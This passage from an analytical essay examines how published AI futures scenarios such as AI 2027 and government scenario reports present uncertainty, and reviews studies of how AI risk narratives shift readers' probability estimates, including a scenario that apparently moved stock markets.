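Governments usually publish several scenarios at once and give each a general direction instead of a long chain of dated events. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policies. The introduction states that "They are not predictions" and that the real future may mix elements of all of them, so readers do not have to choose one. The UK Government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains five scenarios, has the same disclaimer and a notice that it is not government policy. A similar notice might have prevented some of the confusion over the Pentagon's climate scenario in 2004.

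The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) groups futures into four classes, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible. Such classes can cover nearly every possible pace of progress, unlike a grid of four extreme stories, so it makes sense to give each one a probability. But "plausible" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a minister deciding how much to spend preparing for accelerated progress would need to know which.

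The table compares four of these works. It draws on the text of *What 2026 looks like*, the text of *AI 2027* up to the split, and the introductions and announcements of the other two.

| | *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025) | *AI 2040* (2026) | GO-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole story | None | None | None | None |
| Probabilities of steps | None | None for political events, but ranges for the speed of AI progress | None | None |
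| Branch points | None | One, in October 2027, with no probabilities | A deal to delay superintelligence, or none, with no probabilities | Separate scenarios instead |
| Authors' median dates beside the story's dates | None, though a later note gives about 2029 for AGI | "Somewhat longer" than 2027, in a note added in November 2025 | None, and 2040 is a target | None |
| Main disclaimer | Expects the world "to diverge quickly", before the story | "One of many possible futures", in the preface, with later boxes on growing uncertainty | "A recommendation, *not* a prediction", in the launch post | "They are not predictions", in the introduction |

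### False rigor

Critics of *AI 2027* have argued that its research supplements and simulation models make a speculative story look more rigorous than it is. The order of the work gives this some support. Lifland told AXRP that the authors finished most of the computing power forecast early and used its numbers in the story. They finished the forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would improve only after the story had become hard to change. These later forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones, but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Readers may therefore assume that a detailed model produced the 2027 date, which began as Kokotajlo's judgment.

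Two versions of the AI 2027 timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be confused or have left something out. This adjustment is good forecasting practice, but the scenario's main page did not mention his later date until December 2025. A graph on that page was replaced the same month because of a mistake in generating its curve.

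They argue that concreteness made such corrections possible. They invited readers to write competing scenarios, offered prizes for the best, and asked critics to branch off where they thought the story first went wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they put a lot of effort into making concrete, falsifiable predictions, which now help them forecast.

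This is a good defense of publishing numbers, but not of leaving out probabilities, which would have been just as concrete. Readers can compare OpenBrain's revenue with that of real companies, but they cannot test how confident the forecasters were in the figure, because the story gives no probability for it.

### A story written to engage

Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging, and Lifland thought this was probably a very large part of the project's success. His co-authors joke in the preface that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland also said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

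The aim of AI 2027 is reasonable, since a forecast that nobody reads cannot help anyone prepare. But the qualities Lifland describes are the ones that worried Tversky and Kahneman. AI 2027 could have kept its engaging style and corrected for it with a probability next to the text. Instead, most of the numbers on timing were in supplements and blog posts, while the story gave exact months.

### The planning fallacy

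Another objection is that *AI 2027* resembles an overoptimistic project plan. People who forecast their own work tend to imagine everything going smoothly, like the students who expected to finish their assignments early. In the story, two research breakthroughs help produce a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the later milestones follow in August, November and December. A delay at any stage would push back every later stage.

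Kokotajlo and colleagues have partial answers to the criticism that AI 2027 expects progress too soon. They were forecasting other people's work, and Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work but not about someone else's. The AI 2027 forecasts also moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, and in April Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. But these answers defend their median forecasts better than the story, whose schedule was already faster than those medians when it was published.

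### One implausible premise

The newsletter *Faster, Please!* made a broader objection to *AI 2040*. It proposed that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can treat the whole scenario as absurd, just as the law allows a jury to disregard everything said by a witness who lies about one important fact.

If one step in a scenario is impossible, the full scenario can't happen, but its outcome still could if there is a way to reach it without that step. Authors could help readers judge this by marking which events the outcome depends on and which are included only to make the scenario concrete.

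In 2021, Kokotajlo replied to a similar objection by writing that anyone who later used his story's mistakes as evidence against his judgment should produce their own story from the same year that was just as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare storytellers, because they gain nothing by being vague. But readers can't use it to judge how much to believe a story when it first comes out, since the most accurate of several detailed stories may still be wrong about most of what matters.

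## What is known about how AI scenarios change beliefs

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment in which people read *AI 2027* or a similar AI scenario, let alone one comparing versions with and without probabilities or a second ending. The closest evidence comes from experiments with short texts about AI, personalized stories about other risks, a survey at a public talk and a long debate between forecasters. News reports also describe how investors reacted to one scenario.

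A scenario may change how probable readers think an outcome is, how easily they can picture it, how much they worry about it, or how much attention they give it. These can change separately, so someone might worry about AI much more after reading *AI 2027* and still think its "race" ending has a 5% chance. Only a change in judged probability is direct evidence of whether detail makes people overconfident. Even that change may not be a mistake, since a story can contain good reasons that the reader had not considered.

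### Randomized tests of short texts about AI

One experiment did use part of a vivid AI scenario. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional account of the near future. The others were an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and a news article that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

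The passages did not differ significantly in their effects. Opinions moved slightly toward more concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing, so the vivid scenario had no obvious advantage. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. It also measured agreement with statements, which is a rough substitute for asking for probabilities.

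Participants in a smaller experiment did estimate probabilities. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study of 42 people from an online channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first read a paragraph in which China is about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They then decided, as US president, whether to launch a strike, and 38% said yes. All 42 participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China during the next 100 years.

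| Form of cooperation | Average without the scenario | Average with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored project for most AI research | 13% | 20% |

The combined increases were only just statistically significant. None of these events happens in the scenario, so readers were not simply giving a higher probability to what they had just read. The crisis may have reminded them of a reason for governments to cooperate, and having to decide on a strike may also have affected them. The result comes from 42 readers of one forum and needs to be replicated.

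Arguments without a story have had small effects on people's probability estimates. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, which scenarios seldom include, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them.

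The argument that cited expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven at raising estimates. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that this was because it put the experts' figure at around 5%. The public's average was 24%, so people who took the experts seriously had reason to lower their own estimates. Dieckmann's readers had likewise lowered theirs when a report stated a small chance of an attack, so stating a low probability can make an alarming text less alarming.

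The poll also shows that such answers depend heavily on how people are asked to respond. People gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons for ranges such as "under 1%" and "1–5%" than when they used a slider or typed a number. They also rated a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, among the three most compelling of the eleven. This suggests that people can find a text convincing even when it gives them no reason to change their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

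The largest experiments are three preregistered studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants saw five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group saw none. In the first study, the headlines raised ratings of AI's potential to cause catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third study found a similar increase of 0.25 points, but on a ten-point scale the effect was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

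The first study asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. That wording combines two questions, since a person can believe AI could destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and later asked separately about AI's capability, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and how serious it would be. They describe only the effect on capability as consistent. A scenario could likewise persuade readers that a catastrophe is possible, which is a legitimate use of a detailed path, without making them think it probable.

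Dates in a text may also matter less than authors expect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague told three groups that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People told the change was imminent were not significantly more worried than those given a distant date. The experiment measured worry about jobs after a short passage, so a long story that fills each month of 2027 with events might have a stronger effect.

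### Stories about the reader's own life

The best evidence on stories, as opposed to arguments or headlines, comes from research on other subjects. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a web program that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. Participants enter details about themselves, which a language model uses to write the opening of a story. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or rejecting short continuations the program offers.

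The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second experiment had 894 participants, and the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a fixed story by an expert, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

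The researchers measured "psychological closeness", which here meant how clearly people could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the issue felt to their lives. They also measured attitudes, such as support for spending. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the personalized group scored.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
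|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Attitudes, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person in the personalized group felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on closeness was nearly the same for both topics, but the effect on attitudes was weak for science funding and much stronger for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites.

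Published AI scenarios are more like the expert's fixed story, because every reader gets the same text. A fixed story can make an issue feel much closer while hardly changing what people think should be done about it. Subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough estimate of the fixed stories' effect compared with unrelated writing. Closeness increased by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, while attitudes changed by −0.06 and 0.13.

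The comparison for science funding is flawed because the stories differed in plot as well as in whether they were about the participant. The expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, not about cuts. In the satellite experiment, both stories described an attack and the difference in closeness was about the same, so the plot is unlikely to explain all of it. The studies of imagining suggest that greater closeness would come with a higher judged probability, but neither experiment measured how probable people thought the event was.

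The participants' comments show that the same detail can help or hurt a story. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave for why the science story worked, and also for why it failed. Some said it helped them picture the consequences, while others thought no patient would wait that long or doubted that funding cuts would be the cause. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment, yet attitudes changed more there than in the other, so readers can object to a story's details and still respond to it.

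An exact date or revenue figure in an AI scenario may make the story easier for one reader to picture but give another something to reject. More detail therefore may not always make a story more convincing, though it can still sway readers who accept the details.

### A talk about extinction

A before-and-after survey can show whether people changed their estimates, but without a control group it is hard to tell why. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a discussion with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The event was mainly an argument and a debate, so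 the survey is only indirect evidence about how stories change beliefs.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. This overstates the change, because the median could only move by whole ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

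People who had heard less about the subject changed their answers more.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts, 20% of the group, lowered their estimates, which is far too few to show that expertise makes such a talk less persuasive, let alone reverses its effect. The pattern across the other groups is clearer. In the first experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the effects were also larger among people who knew less about science funding. A scenario may likewise most influence readers who are new to the subject and least able to judge its steps.

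Random changes of mind cannot easily explain the result, since 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. But people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question. Soares co-wrote the book, spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, so he had a stake in the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure.

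The 70% is also a conditional probability, because people were told to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". It is therefore not the audience's estimate of the overall danger. Someone who gives a 70% chance of disaster under that assumption and a 10% chance if governments intervene, and who thinks the two cases are equally likely, would put the overall chance at 40%.

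The event also made people more confident in their estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek's students also became more confident after reading scenarios. The people at Harvard had heard arguments and objections, which can justify more confidence than a hypothetical story does, but an hour is a short time to become sure about such a question.

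### Eight weeks of debate

People who already disagreed about AI risk have changed their probabilities less after long exposure to arguments than people did in this single evening. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, studied 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

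The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups ended slightly closer together, but the debate may not have been the reason. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not a major cause of the remaining gap.

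These results don't show that a talk or a story is more persuasive than a long debate, because the debate's organizers had recruited people with strong and opposing views, many of whom already knew the arguments. The Harvard attendees who knew the subject best also hardly changed their views. People in such projects may also revise their views in ways that a single probability does not capture. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

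The dispute was partly about arguments that depend on many steps. The worried group gave these arguments more weight, while the skeptics doubted that they were useful for forecasting. The two groups still disagreed about this after 80 hours of work. Their disagreement resembles the one between people who fear the conjunction fallacy and people who fear the multiple-stage fallacy.

The two groups agreed much more when the question covered more outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population, or very low well-being. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final estimate was more than 160 times the skeptics'. A scenario that ends in extinction within a few years covers only one of these outcomes, so a reader's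 disbelief in it is weak evidence about whether they expect AI to do serious harm eventually.

### A scenario that worried investors

One AI scenario reached a large audience whose reactions are publicly documented. On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if from June 2028. In the story, AI agents have replaced many office workers, consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its 2026 peak.

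The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the firm stressed its scenario was a "thought experiment" and not a forecast. Yet an AI-generated summary at the top of the same article began one of its points with "The report predicts". Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) likewise stated in its headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. News coverage had already confused the modal date in *AI 2027* with a median, and here it presented an invented figure as a forecast within a day. These examples show only what publishers wrote, so they don't reveal how probable readers thought the crash was.

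The Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points that Monday, and only 27% of stocks rose. The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the scenario the main reason but noted that investors were already nervous about AI. According to Oninvest, every stock named in the scenario fell by several percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that self-published fiction had perhaps, for the first time, helped cause a fall in the market.

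The timing makes some effect likely but doesn't show how large it was. Investors had been reading alarming essays about AI all month, including one by the AI executive Matt Shumer that had 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how AI news affects share prices, also lists both that Monday and the following day in its calendar of events, so other news may have contributed. The fall in the named stocks is somewhat better evidence than the fall in the whole market. But these were companies that AI might threaten, so any bad news about AI could have hurt them. Comparing them with similar companies that the scenario didn't name would be more informative.

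Even if the scenario caused the whole fall, investors need not have found it probable. Suppose it led them to raise the chance of a 38% crash from 2% to 5%. The expected loss would increase by

(0.05 − 0.02) × 38% = 1.14%

Prices could therefore drop by about 1% while investors still thought the crash had only a 5% chance of happening. Such a drop could be an overreaction to a vivid story or a sensible response to a risk they had overlooked. Some investors may have sold without changing their view of the economy, because they expected others to read the story and sell.

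Others disputed the story's economics. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as an attack on the scenario's account of how the economy works. A published story gives critics definite steps to challenge, as *AI 2027* was meant to do. But the rebuttal came after the market had fallen, so investors who sold on Monday did so without having read it.
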